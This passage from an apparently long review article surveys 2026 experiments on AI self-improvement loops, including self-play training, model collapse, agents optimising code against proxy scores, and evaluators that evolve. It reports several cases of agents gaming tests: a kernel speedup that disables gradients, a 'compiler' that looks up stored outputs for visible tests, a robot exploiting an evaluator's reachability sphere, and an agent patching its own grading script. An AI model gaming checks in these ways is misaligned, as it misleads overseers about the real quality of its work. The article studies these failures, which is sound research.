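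1. The challenger writes maths questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. If a share q of the answers agree with the most common one, the challenger's reward is 1 − 2|q − ½|, less a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch.
2. The trained challenger writes 8,000 questions. The loop keeps those on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers agree, and uses the most common answer as the label.
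3. The solver trains by reinforcement learning, earning 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise.

*V-Zero* (2026) filters multiple-choice questions about images in nearly the same way, keeping those with a vote share between 0.3 and 0.8. This removes questions that are too easy and some that are ambiguous or impossible. But the challenger gets the most reward when the solver's answers are split, which is when a vote is least reliable, so the curriculum itself tends to degrade the labels.

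Huang and colleagues measured this on a model with 4 billion parameters, using Google's Gemini for reference answers. They also tried one shared model in both roles:

| Round | Labels correct, two models | Average maths score | Labels correct, shared model | Average maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.06 | 63.4% | 47.31 |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.44 | 46.6% | 46.95 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.12 | 32.6% | 45.57 |
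| 4 | 42.2% | 46.52 | 33.8% | 43.89 |

With GPT-4o as the reference, on 200 questions a round, label accuracy was higher but also fell, from 79% to 69% to 63%. The base model had scored 42.57, so the model did improve, mostly in the first round. The two-model loop then kept improving slightly while about half its labels were wrong.

It could do so partly because the vote was still better than a single attempt. On the third round's questions, the voted labels matched GPT-4o's answers 63% of the time, while no version of the solver did so more than 50.5% of the time. Some of the gain may also have little to do with the labels. Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that certain Qwen models improve on maths benchmarks even when they train on random rewards. R-Zero's maths gains were about 5 to 7 points on Qwen models and 2 to 3 points on models derived from Llama.

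Huang and colleagues doubt that label noise, the obvious explanation, is the only cause of the later fall. They note that a model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first round, when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the larger model peaked when only 48.8% were. This comparison probably overstates the difference, because the models declined on labels of closer accuracy, 53.4% for the smaller model in the second round and 42.2% for the larger one in the fourth. Still, the larger model improved on labels worse than those on which the smaller one declined, so no single level of noise explains both declines. Huang and colleagues suggest that model collapse may also contribute.

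### Training on generated data

Model collapse is the degradation of models that train on the output of earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known demonstration in *Nature* in 2024. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a replacement for that text, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. Later models predicted real text less accurately, and the rarer parts of the original distribution disappeared first.

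A toy case shows how this happens without anyone introducing an error. Suppose a normal distribution is fitted to 100 numbers by maximum likelihood, 100 new numbers are drawn from it, another distribution is fitted to those, and so on. The expected variance shrinks by 1% in every generation because each sample misses some of the extremes and no later sample can restore them. After 100 generations, 37% of the variance is left.

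The result depends on discarding the real data. Shumailov and colleagues found that keeping 10% of it made the decline much milder. Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in 2024 that people usually add generated data to what they already have. In their analysis of linear regression, test error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each dataset replaces the last. If the datasets accumulate, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first generation's error. Feng and colleagues showed the same year that filtering generated data with even an imperfect verifier can also prevent collapse if the verifier separates good examples from bad ones well enough.

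R-Zero has neither protection, because it uses no outside data and its filter measures agreement rather than truth. But it still helped when combined with real data. Fine-tuning the 4-billion-parameter model on human-labelled maths problems after R-Zero gave a score 2.35 points higher than fine-tuning on those problems alone.

Sound verification doesn't guarantee a better result either. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, *Absolute Zero*, which checks answers with code, improved maths performance less than R-Zero did on all four models, though it did better in general reasoning on one of them. *Absolute Zero* trained on programming tasks, and accurate feedback on programming may improve a model's maths less than noisy feedback on maths itself.

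### Loops that kept improving

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest sustained run among these experiments. It trains a challenger and a solver together, as R-Zero does, but replaces the vote with a separate reward model that also learns as the loop runs. A reward model trained on its own rankings could reinforce its biases, so J-Zero trains it on pairs of answers ranked by how they were produced. In one kind of pair, the solver's answer ranks above the challenger's, because only the solver is trained to answer well. In the other, an answer assembled from solved subtasks ranks above the solver's direct answer.

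J-Zero started from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and improved in each of ten rounds. Its average on benchmarks with checkable answers rose from 44.9 to 54.4, and its average on open-ended benchmarks rose from 9.6 to 20.8. In the same comparison, R-Zero and another self-training method, G-Zero, peaked after two rounds.

With a frozen judge, the loop levelled off after about three rounds and ended 1.7 points lower on checkable tasks and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones than with an adapting judge. A good frozen judge thus accounts for most of the improvement, and adapting it accounts for about a sixth of the gain on checkable tasks and two-fifths of the gain on open-ended ones.

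Chu and colleagues checked the constructed pairs with Claude Opus 4.8. In the first round, it agreed with 88% of the rankings based on role but only 21% of those based on subtasks, so most of the subtask rankings were probably reversed. By the later rounds, agreement on role pairs fell to about 66% because both models did poorly on the harder questions, while agreement on subtask pairs rose to between 70% and 80%. Errors in the two kinds of pair peaked at different times, which may be why the loop kept working despite these errors.

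J-Zero still relies on some outside data, because its judge began as an off-the-shelf reward model already trained on a large set of preferences. Chu and colleagues also used the benchmark averages to decide when to stop, so the benchmarks were not strictly held out. That is unlikely to explain a steady rise of 9 points on tests with answer keys. The open-ended gain is harder to interpret, because most of it came from AlpacaEval, where the score rose from 6.2 to 28.6, and AlpacaEval's model judge may share preferences with the reward model.

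*MM-Zero* (2026) reports a shorter run of improvement in models that process images. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters raised its average accuracy on visual maths from 50.7% to 54.1% in three rounds without outside data. After two more rounds, it had reached 56.6% and was still improving. These results are encouraging, but five rounds are too few to rule out a later decline, since R-Zero's larger model also improved for three rounds before it declined.

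### Self-judged research work

These experiments mostly concern questions with short answers, but *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied self-judging to small research projects in finance, robotics and pharmacy. In its system, MASS, the model Qwen3.6-27B writes a plan that divides a project among copies of itself, carries out the plan, compares the result with its best so far, and revises the plan. It then runs the best plan for each project 18 times, ranks the results, and trains on the records of the top 15 runs. The training prompt omits the plan, so the model has to learn to organise the work without one.

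For the audit, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 compare outputs on three projects that the training had not used. The trained model beat the original in 53.9% of comparisons after one cycle and 69.9% after two. On public benchmarks the picture was more mixed:

| Benchmark | How it is graded | Original | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLR-Bench (research papers, 0–10) | Model judges | 1.58 | 2.40 |
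| AstaBench (research reports, share of checklist) | Model judge | 0.053 | 0.067 |
| ScienceAgentBench (scientific programs) | Running the program | 28.8% | 31.7% |
| DSBench (data modelling, normalised score) | Hidden labels | 0.473 | 0.482 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | Hidden tests | 37.5% | 35.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Test suite | 62.6% | 61.1% |

The trained model gained on the model-judged benchmarks because it delivered more papers and reports. On MLR-Bench, where a missing paper scores zero, the original model delivered a paper in 31 of 60 attempts and the trained model in 50. The average score among delivered papers fell slightly, from 3.07 to 2.88. On AstaBench, the number of reports rose from 60 to 91 out of 120, while the average score per report fell from 0.105 to 0.088. These gains don't establish that MASS learned to please model judges,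 especially since the model-judged benchmarks also contain different work from the last two.

The model had become better at finishing projects, a useful skill that the judges were right to reward. It is unclear whether its research improved, because the extra papers may come from harder projects that the original model never completed. But these averages show no sign of better research judgement, and MASS did not require the model to choose its own problems.

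MASS also offers some evidence of a better improver. Lee and colleagues had the original model carry out both its own plans and those of the once-trained model. The trained model's plans won 64% of the comparisons. This is close to a swap test, because the same model executed both sets. But each model had used its own executor and judge while searching for plans, so the trained model's advantage may not come from better planning alone. The audit also consisted of model verdicts again.

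## Experiments in which AI agents improve code against a score

A loop that improves code can run the code and measure the result instead of relying on a model's opinion of its own work. But the loop needs quick measurements, such as timing one component by itself or running a few dozen tests on a large program, and these usually cover only part of the job. Several experiments in 2026 let agents optimise a quick measurement for many steps, then applied a more demanding one that the agents never saw.

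### Faster parts in programs that are no faster

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, include as an appendix an earlier study by their company, Weco, which builds research agents. In it, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each ran a tree search, which branches from promising candidates, for 100 steps on every task. The study compared two measurements of each result:

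| | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 43 kernels (routines that run one operation on a graphics processor) | 10 contest problems, such as scheduling and packing |
| Score the agent saw | Speed of the kernel by itself | Result on a few test cases |
| Real task | Speed of training a whole model that uses the kernel | Result on the full hidden set of cases |
| Better score, no real gain | 73.8% of optimisations | 46.8% of optimisations |

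The study counts every case in the last row as reward hacking. Some cases are, such as edits that speed up a kernel by disabling the gradients that training needs. But the definition also includes legitimate improvements. If a kernel takes up 2% of training time and an agent makes it 1.5 times as fast, training takes only 0.7% less time. Timing noise can easily hide that gain, and the study would then count the improvement as a hack. The 73.8% is therefore better read as how often a faster kernel did not measurably improve the program around it. This is still a problem for a loop that counts faster kernels as progress.

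On KernelBench, the gap between the share of tasks with a better score and the share with a real gain grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 search steps to 57.8 after 100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the early steps find most of the legitimate gains and that later steps increasingly select exploits. The figures fit that explanation, but the gap would also have grown this much if three-quarters of score gains had not been real throughout, because the share of tasks with any score gain rose from 35% to 77%.

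Bertran and colleagues found that agents hardly overfit their validation sets. The ALE-Bench result seems to contradict this, but their validation sets were far larger than the few test cases in the ALE-Bench experiment. The estimates are also rough because they come from ten problems. The rate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 33%, give or take 13 points.

Weco also had the model review its own search history for signs of hacking. When the model did this after every improvement in the score, the hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on KernelBench but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench. Reviews at a random 15% of steps also helped on KernelBench, while reviews at 10% or 20% did not. No obvious mechanism would work only at 15%, so much of this variation may be noise.

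### Tests of features and tests of whole programs

SpecBench has 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and a visible set of tests, each of which checks one feature. Hidden tests combine the features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test might check all three in one query. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests the reward hacking gap.

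Every model tested could pass nearly all the visible tests, so these tests barely distinguished strong models from weak ones. The hidden tests did distinguish them, and weaker models had larger gaps between their visible and hidden pass rates. In runs with Claude Code, the pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. The gap also grew with program size. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation between runs. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap.

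One run shows how a loop can choose the worse program. Asked to write a C compiler, an agent produced a genuine one of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same search, it used an existing compiler to work out the expected outputs for the visible tests, then produced a 2,900-line program that looked up each test in a table and printed the stored output. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search chose it over the genuine compiler.

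Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote a separate routine for each feature and the routines did not work together, so one database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. A programmer without the skill to design a coherent database would leave the same gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, which suggests that much of what SpecBench measures is lack of skill. The score overstates quality whether the agent exploits the tests or lacks skill, but the remedy differs. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined features, the gap on the SQL database task fell from 35 points to 9, so the agents had mainly lacked the right signal on that task. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points.

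Code can also score higher on visible tests than on hidden ones when a person closely supervises the work. Claude Opus 4.6 had earlier written a 186,000-line C compiler under such supervision, guided by more than 900 established test programs. On SpecBench's compiler task, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the failures were invalid programs that it compiled instead of rejecting. The tests that guided its development contained only valid programs, so they did not penalise this error.

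### A robot that kept passing its tests

In *SpecBench*, the visible tests left out how the parts fit together. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes what happened in a long experiment when a loop improved the parts of a chain one at a time. Coding agents controlled the software of a simulated kitchen robot. They wrote its task programs and skills, and could find and install outside models for vision and planning. The main task, putting mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, took about fifteen steps.

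Each proposed change to a skill first had to fix a recorded failure. It was then compared with the old version in new scenes and on a task the agent never saw. Over 123 rounds, the agents' changes kept passing, but the robot never completed the fridge task.

Some of the tests were wrong. For much of the run, the evaluator counted an object as reachable if it lay within a sphere around the base of the robot's arm. The agent learned to park the robot so that the object lay on the sphere's surface. In hundreds of recorded successes, the object was within a millimetre of that surface, and the grasps that followed fell short. Other tests were too weak. About two dozen changes passed only because they fixed failures the agent had already seen, and nearly half of the differences that appeared in new scenes disappeared on a rerun.

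Even a sound improvement to one skill could have almost no effect. Wang writes the change in task success S from improving step j as

ΔS = π · Δp · q

where π is the chance of reaching step j, Δp the increase in its success rate, and q the chance of completing the remaining steps afterwards. Suppose the robot reaches the grasp in 5% of attempts and would finish the task after 10% of successful grasps. Raising the success rate of grasping by 20 points then raises task success by only 0.1 points. The grasp is also hard to test, since only about two of every 40 attempts started from the beginning would get that far. The loop therefore kept working on the first steps, where failures were plentiful. In round 118 the agent did produce a better grasp, which won repeated comparisons on unseen scenes, and five more rounds passed without a single success on any task.

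Wang concludes that the agent was rarely the bottleneck. The best evidence comes from early in the run, when the robot could not see the objects it was looking for. Once the evaluator reported this correctly, the agent asked for a model that chooses new viewpoints, found a bug in the planner it received, and built a working search skill.

The top shelf is a less convincing case. The robot's vision models could find shelves but could not tell which was the top one, so the agent wrote geometric rules to identify it, and the skill grew to about 3,000 lines with 33 adjustable thresholds. An openly available vision-language model with 7 billion parameters identified the correct shelf in all four recorded views Wang tried. The agent didn't ask for such a model until a person suggested it. Wang blames the loop, whose instructions were to repair a failing component and which lost many of the agent's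 requests. But the agent had asked for a new kind of model when the robot couldn't see its targets, so part of the failure looks like poor research judgement.

People made 113 repairs to the tests, memory and instructions during the run, about twice the number of the agent's accepted changes. As this was one run with no control, we can't tell how much a better agent alone, or better tests alone, would have changed the result.

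### Harnesses evolved on one benchmark

Other loops do improve the final product, and for these the main uncertainty is how widely the improvement applies. The Mendel Gödel Machine, described by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, evolves coding agents that rewrite their own harnesses while the underlying language model stays fixed. Its predecessor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, edits an agent after studying one failed attempt at one task. The new system also compares an agent's attempts at different tasks, and different agents' attempts at the same task. Liu and colleagues ran both on 60 tasks from Polyglot, a benchmark of self-contained programming problems, and then froze the resulting harnesses and tried them on two benchmarks of repairs to real software:

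| Tasks solved | Initial agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot (the evolution tasks) | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The newer system gained 42.4 points on its evolution tasks, which came from Polyglot, and 10.0 and 13.3 points on the other two benchmarks. Points are not quite comparable between an easy benchmark and a hard one, but the contrast is just as strong in the odds of solving a task, which rose about thirteenfold on Polyglot and less than twofold on the other two. The older system's loss on SWE-bench Pro deserves little weight, because it would amount to two tasks if that test set also had 60.

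The harness solved 93.3% of the full set of 225 Polyglot tasks, which includes its 60 tasks, so it had not just memorised those 60. It had become good at Polyglot as a whole, but only part of that skill was useful elsewhere. Testing on fresh tasks from the same benchmark would have shown nearly the entire gain, and so greatly overstated how much better the agent had become at programming in general.

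Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, tried to make such gains travel further by restricting the search. (Regularisation, the R in their title that does the work, means limiting how closely a system can fit its training data.) Their loop keeps the whole harness open to editing but adds these rules:

- Each proposal may contain fewer separate edits as the run goes on, which makes it easier to see what caused a change in the score.
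- A model reads each proposal before it gets a score, and rejects edits that mention particular tasks or answers.
- Repeated runs of the unchanged harness show how much the score varies by chance. The loop rejects any candidate that falls below the best score so far by more than this margin.
- When a gain exceeds the margin, the increase in running cost must satisfy ΔC ≤ β₀ + β₁ΔS, where ΔC is the relative increase in tokens, ΔS the gain in score, and β₀ and β₁ are constants.
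- The loop marks components for deletion if they have produced no measured gain for some time.

Without these rules, the loop scored 92.8 on its evolution tasks, the highest of any version. Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that it averaged 40.3 on other benchmarks, within a point of the harness it started from. Nearly all its apparent progress was specific to the evolution tasks.

With the rules, the gains were smaller but carried over to held-out tasks. In coding, the score rose by 6.0 points on the evolution benchmark and 1.8 on SWE-bench Verified, which the loop never used. In engineering design, the corresponding gains were 4.9 and 4.3 points. In legal work, the harness gained 1.1 points on the evolution tasks, 2.3 on held-out tasks from the same benchmark, and about 4 on three benchmarks of other office work. It also used 30% fewer tokens than the harness from the unrestricted loop. A single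 gain of a few points is hard to distinguish from noise, but an increase on all six held-out sets is fairly strong evidence that the method works.

### Does the next attempt use the last one's feedback?

A loop can find a better candidate because the agent has learned from earlier scores, or just because it has had more tries. In *RSIBench-Data*, a benchmark by Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), an agent repeatedly designs training data for a language model, sees how the trained model scores, and revises the data. The training method, the starting model and the tests stay the same. Four agents, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, each worked on six benchmarks, with up to 16 hours and $500 of training for each run.

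In 14 of the 24 runs, a later attempt beat the first. Meng and colleagues count this as evidence that agents can learn from feedback, but they warn that of the 23 runs that continued after reaching their best score, 18 ended below it and 5 matched it.

The warning is weaker than it sounds. No attempt after the best one can beat it, so a sequence of random attempts would produce much the same result. The count of 14 gives no sign that the agents' later attempts were generally better than their first. Runs here usually had four or five attempts. If each were equally likely to be the best, the first would win roughly a quarter of the time and a later one would win in about 18 of 24 runs, though ties and uneven run lengths make this comparison rough.

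Individual runs are more persuasive. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 5 stayed below 15% for eight attempts, then jumped to 55%, which is too large a change to be luck. But in 4 of the 24 runs, the model the agent finally chose scored lower than the starting model. The final scores also come from the same tasks that guided the choice, so they are not a fully independent test.

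Meng and colleagues also had an agent running on Kimi K2.6 prepare data to train Kimi K2.6 itself. Its first evaluated attempt scored 8% on software repairs, and fixing the data raised this to 21%. The original model scored 33%, so the agent had only undone part of the damage from its own training. The attempt it selected, at 22%, was a control in which it had trained the model for one step on a single tiny example. That model should be almost identical to the original, so some of the 11-point difference probably comes from noise or from the way the test served the trained models.

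### AIDE²: grades from data the agent never sees

Many research loops try to raise a single score. Akhbari's example is the Automated Alignment Researcher, which searches this way for methods of making AI systems behave as intended. Akhbari warns that the gap between such a score and real quality is often large. A possible defence is to give an agent one score to work towards and use a different one to decide whether to keep its code.

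*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Weco's AIDE², which has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives code and a public score, and edits the code until it has spent a fixed dollar budget on model calls and on running its programs. It then submits one solution. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's code, including how it searches and what it remembers.

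To grade a rewritten agent a, the system runs it on T tasks from machine learning, algorithm design and harness engineering. It scores each submitted solution on private data and takes the average:

g(a) = (1/T) · Σ r_priv(x_t)

Here x_t is the solution that the agent submitted for task t, and r_priv is that solution's private score. The outer loop keeps a rewrite only if its g is the highest so far. The fixed budget prevents an agent from scoring higher by spending more, so a real rise in g means more progress per dollar.

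The main run started from AIDE₀, a simplified version of an older Weco agent, and lasted eight days. It tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, the last at step 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 of AIDE-human, a production agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites, so the main run was not the only one to succeed. AIDE-human also ran the outer loop, and a separate test of whether a discovered agent would run it better was inconclusive.

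Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in selection. AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₈₅ are the versions accepted at those steps, and the ranges are one standard error:

| Agent | ALE-Bench (algorithms) | MLE-Bench (machine learning) | WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) | FML-Bench (research code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
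| AIDE₄₇ | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| AIDE₈₅ | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| AIDE-human | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

Both discovered agents clearly beat the one they started from. They also beat the human-built agent by a large margin on ALE-Bench and probably beat it on WeatherBench 2, but differ from it little or not at all on the other two. The weather gain is especially interesting because the selection tasks did not include weather forecasting, although it rests on one task with three runs for each agent. The last two rewrites raised the grade but produced a clear gain only on ALE-Bench. That may be an early sign of signal decay, or those rewrites may just have suited one kind of problem.

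Much of the improvement came from sending the model shorter requests. AIDE₀ put its full history into every request, whereas AIDE₈₅ used a short summary, which made its requests about 50 times smaller by the end of runs on two of the benchmarks. Shorter requests cost less, which leaves money for more attempts. This can't explain all of the improvement, because AIDE₈₅ still did better on FML-Bench, which fixed the number of steps instead of the cost. AIDE₈₅ also searched differently. It divided its attempts among five general strategies and, every five steps, continued from its best solution so far under a different strategy. Both changes made the agent better at optimising a given score, but neither involved choosing which problem or score to work on.

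### What the private grade explains

The private grade changed which rewrites the loop kept. About a quarter of the rewrites that failed the private grade had beaten the current agent on the public score, so a loop that selected on the public score could have adopted some of them. This helps explain why the AIDE² gains held up better outside the selection tasks than those of the unrestricted loop in *RRSI*, although the wider range of tasks may also have helped.

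But the private grade is hidden only from the inner agent. The outer agent reads it after every rewrite and always builds on the highest-scoring version, so for the outer loop the grade is an ordinary quality signal, and a rewrite can be selected because it scored well by chance. Some rejected rewrites fell short by only 0.004 to 0.007, less than the usual variation between runs. The four external benchmarks are therefore the real check on improvement.

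Part of the rise in the grade may not reflect better research. One task's private scoring script crashed whenever a single test case failed, and AIDE₈₅ included a patch that prevented the crash. Srikanth and colleagues observe that the system repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. The repair was sensible, but it could have raised the agent's grade without improving its solutions. It also shows that the agent's code could affect its own grading, which an agent could have abused with a less benign patch.

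The most surprising result is that the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for AIDE₀ to 39% for AIDE₄₇ and 32% for AIDE₈₅, compared with 39% for AIDE-human. Srikanth and colleagues tested 38 combinations of a kernel and a model that uses it, comparing the kernel's speed by itself with its speed inside the model's training. They counted a hack when the kernel had a speedup above 1.02× by itself but either lost over half of that speedup in training or crashed there. The rates are not comparable with the 73.8% in the earlier Weco study, which used a different definition and five times as many search steps.

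The count fell from 21 to 12 of 38 cases. That is probably a real change, but the three-case advantage over the human-built agent could easily be chance. The selection tasks included no kernels and the grade didn't measure hacking, so the outer loop can't have selected for this result directly. It may have done so indirectly, since an agent that exploits quirks of the public score tends to do badly on private data.

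A simpler possible explanation for the fall in hacking is that AIDE₈₅ adds a fixed instruction to every request for code, reminding the model that a hidden private test will score the solution and that it should prefer robust approaches. This instruction could reduce hacking by itself. Another new safeguard, a rule against choosing solutions with abnormally high scores, almost certainly did not help, because replaying it over the benchmark runs never changed which solution the agent chose. Srikanth and colleagues say they cannot identify which rewrites caused the fall. Adding only the instruction to AIDE₀ and repeating the kernel test would be an easy way to check the instruction's effect. Testing the effect of private grading would take a second full run that selects on the public score.

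## Experiments in which AI builds or revises the evaluator

People wrote the tests in nearly all of those experiments, and a loop can improve until every candidate passes. The scores then no longer separate better candidates from worse ones. In one search for an agent that writes scientific papers, a fixed reviewer agent eventually accepted all 75 papers in its sample, so it could no longer guide the search.

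In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) ran that search as a control for a system that replaces its judges as it goes. They named the system after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that a species must keep evolving just to survive among competitors that also evolve.

### A loop that replaces its own judge

The search works as follows:

1. It keeps an archive of workspaces. Each holds task agents (such as a paper writer), evaluators (such as a paper reviewer) and a meta-agent that can edit all of their code. At each step, the search either has a meta-agent produce an edited copy of a workspace or tries an existing workspace on one task.
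2. Between checkpoints, one frozen evaluator grades every task agent. Meanwhile, the evaluators in newer workspaces take a test of their own, called the anchor. This is a fixed set of items with known labels, such as papers that a conference accepted or rejected.
3. At a checkpoint, the evaluator with the best anchor score takes over. The current one stays if there is a tie.
4. The search erases every record that depended on the old evaluator, since verdicts from a lenient judge and a strict one don't share a scale. It regrades old work only when it returns to it.

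The anchor score is a deliberately low estimate of an evaluator's accuracy. It is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, where S and F are the numbers of right and wrong verdicts. An evaluator that got 8 of 10 items right scores about 0.53, while one that got 70 of 100 right scores about 0.62, so a few lucky verdicts aren't enough to win.

In some runs, the search also tries to correct the faults of the judge it has just replaced. It collects the outputs that judge accepted and scores the next judge partly on the share of them it rejects. That share counts for a quarter of the score, accuracy on items with positive labels for half, and accuracy on items with negative labels for the remaining quarter.

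### Results against frozen evaluators

The baseline was a version of the Huxley-Gödel Machine whose evaluators stay frozen. These are the best agents from each search:

| Task | Held-out grading | Frozen evaluators | Evolving evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software changes) | Hidden tests, 28 tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot (programming problems) | Hidden tests, 166 tasks | 69.9% | 71.7% |
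| Paper writing | Four model reviewers, 100 papers | 21.8% accepted | 40.5% accepted |
| Proof writing | Three model graders, 20 problems | 3.73 of 7 | 4.33 of 7 |

The coding gains were measured with the most trustworthy graders, but they amount to two extra tasks on DeepSWE and three on Polyglot, and each method's search was run only once. It is also doubtful that better judging produced the DeepSWE gain. Iacob and colleagues compared each code reviewer's verdicts with the test results and found that every reviewer before the last accepted more than 80% of the failing patches. The winning coder appeared after only three of the eleven replacements, well before the last reviewer, the only useful one, was introduced. Something else about the search may have helped, since most accepted edits changed code that the coder and the reviewer share.

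These reviewers also show a weakness in the replacement rule, which requires a new judge to beat its predecessor but sets no minimum standard. Even the last reviewer accepted only 35% of the patches that passed the tests, and 21% of those that failed.

The improvement in paper writing is much larger, and all four reviewers preferred the evolved writer's papers. One reviewer came from the same search as the evolved writer, but without that reviewer the acceptance rates would still be about 44% for the evolved writer and 26% for the writer it was compared with. However, the reviewers and writers all ran on GPT-5.5, so the reviewers may share biases that human readers don't have. The reviewers also disagreed about how good the papers were, with one accepting 5% of the evolved writer's papers and another accepting 86%.

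That most lenient reviewer, from the baseline search, accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. Penalising reviewers for accepting earlier AI papers produced one that accepted about 30% of each kind. Iacob and colleagues describe this as correcting a bias in favour of AI text. The change would be a correction if the AI papers were about as good as the human ones, but nobody with relevant expertise read the AI papers. The new reviewer agreed with the human decisions on 80% of held-out papers, compared with 88% for the lenient one.

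The proof results need the most careful interpretation. The evolved prover scored 4.33, which also beat the 4.07 scored by IMO25, a human-built pipeline for the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the panel included the grader that had evolved alongside the prover. Without that grader, the evolved prover scores 4.03, against 4.08 for IMO25 and 3.60 for the frozen-evaluator baseline. Judging by the averages, its own grader gave it about 4.9. That grader agreed with human graders more often than the others did, so the extra marks could be deserved. With only 20 problems and a standard error of about 0.4 points, none of these differences is reliable. A few mathematicians could settle the matter by grading the proofs.

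In the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*, an account for general readers, Iacob says that an agent "can only get as good as the test that scores it". The same limit applies to the evaluators, which are tested against the anchor. The paper acknowledges that a good anchor keeps evaluators accurate but confines them to its own standard. The team calls the work preliminary.

### Building an evaluator from nothing

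The Red Queen system starts with labelled examples for each kind of judge. In *EvalResearchBench*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents design a test that uses few resources and can stand in for tests that use many, a task closer to what a research loop would need.

Each agent has three hours, $100 for its own thinking and $100 for trial runs. It gets descriptions of established benchmarks in coding, office work and reasoning, along with some published scores, and it can try out questions on four AI models. It must then freeze a test of at least 100 questions, with grading code and fixed weights. Zhang and colleagues ran each frozen test on 13 models, including nine that the agent could not try, and compared the results with published scores on 14 benchmarks. The agent had not seen the scores for eight of those benchmarks.

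They measured agreement in two ways. Pairwise agreement is the share of model pairs that the new test ranks in the same order as the benchmark. The other measure, called Score, also requires the numbers to match:

Score = 100 · 2Cov(x, y) / [Var(x) + Var(y) + (x̄ − ȳ)²]

where x is a model's result on the new test and y its published result.

The best test by pairwise agreement, built by Grok 4.7, ordered 74.9% of pairs of models correctly. Guessing would give 50%, and no test could exceed 91.2% because the benchmarks sometimes disagree about which of two models is better. Grok's test covered about 60% of the distance from guessing to that maximum. As a simple baseline, a program drew 120 questions at random from 16 public question sets that people had chosen. This baseline ordered 68.3% of pairs correctly. On the same models, only four of the eight agents with complete results beat it, two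 of them by less than a percentage point.

The highest Score was 22.8 out of 100, from GPT-6 Astra's test. This is better than it sounds, because no single number can match the results of two of the coding benchmarks. The six models they share average under 1% on one and 88% on the other.

The agents often noticed faults in their trial questions and repaired them, but serious ones remained:

- Claude Fable 5's test was so expensive that it exhausted the assessment budget after producing 20 of the 39 required scores.
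- Grok put 94% of the weight for office work on six of its 20 questions, having chosen weights that fitted the few models it could see. Equal weights would have raised its overall Score from 22 to 37.
- DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote questions that contain their own answers. One asks for a letter count and also supplies the text to output.
- In Astra's spreadsheet questions, 46 of 96 responses hit the length limit before giving a final answer.

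Removing the spreadsheet questions cut Astra's agreement on office work by 12.6 percentage points. A question can thus predict a benchmark partly by measuring which models finish within a limit, even though it appears to measure something else.

This is one reason why agreement with an existing benchmark can't prove that a new test is valid. If the benchmark has a fault, a test that reproduces the fault will agree with it better than a test that avoids it. Stronger models also tend to do better at most things, so many different tests will put 13 very unequal models in roughly the right order. A research loop usually has to detect much smaller differences, such as whether one edit made one system slightly better. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement before anyone had selected systems against the new tests, so their results don't show how quickly the signal would decay in use. Each agent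 also built only one test, which makes the ranking of the agents unreliable.

### Rubrics that an adversary attacks first

A common signal for work without an answer key is a rubric, a weighted list of things an answer should include or avoid. Models can write rubrics cheaply, but other models can exploit them by mentioning each expected topic without saying anything useful about it. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, classified nearly 99% of model-written question-rubric pairs as exploitable.

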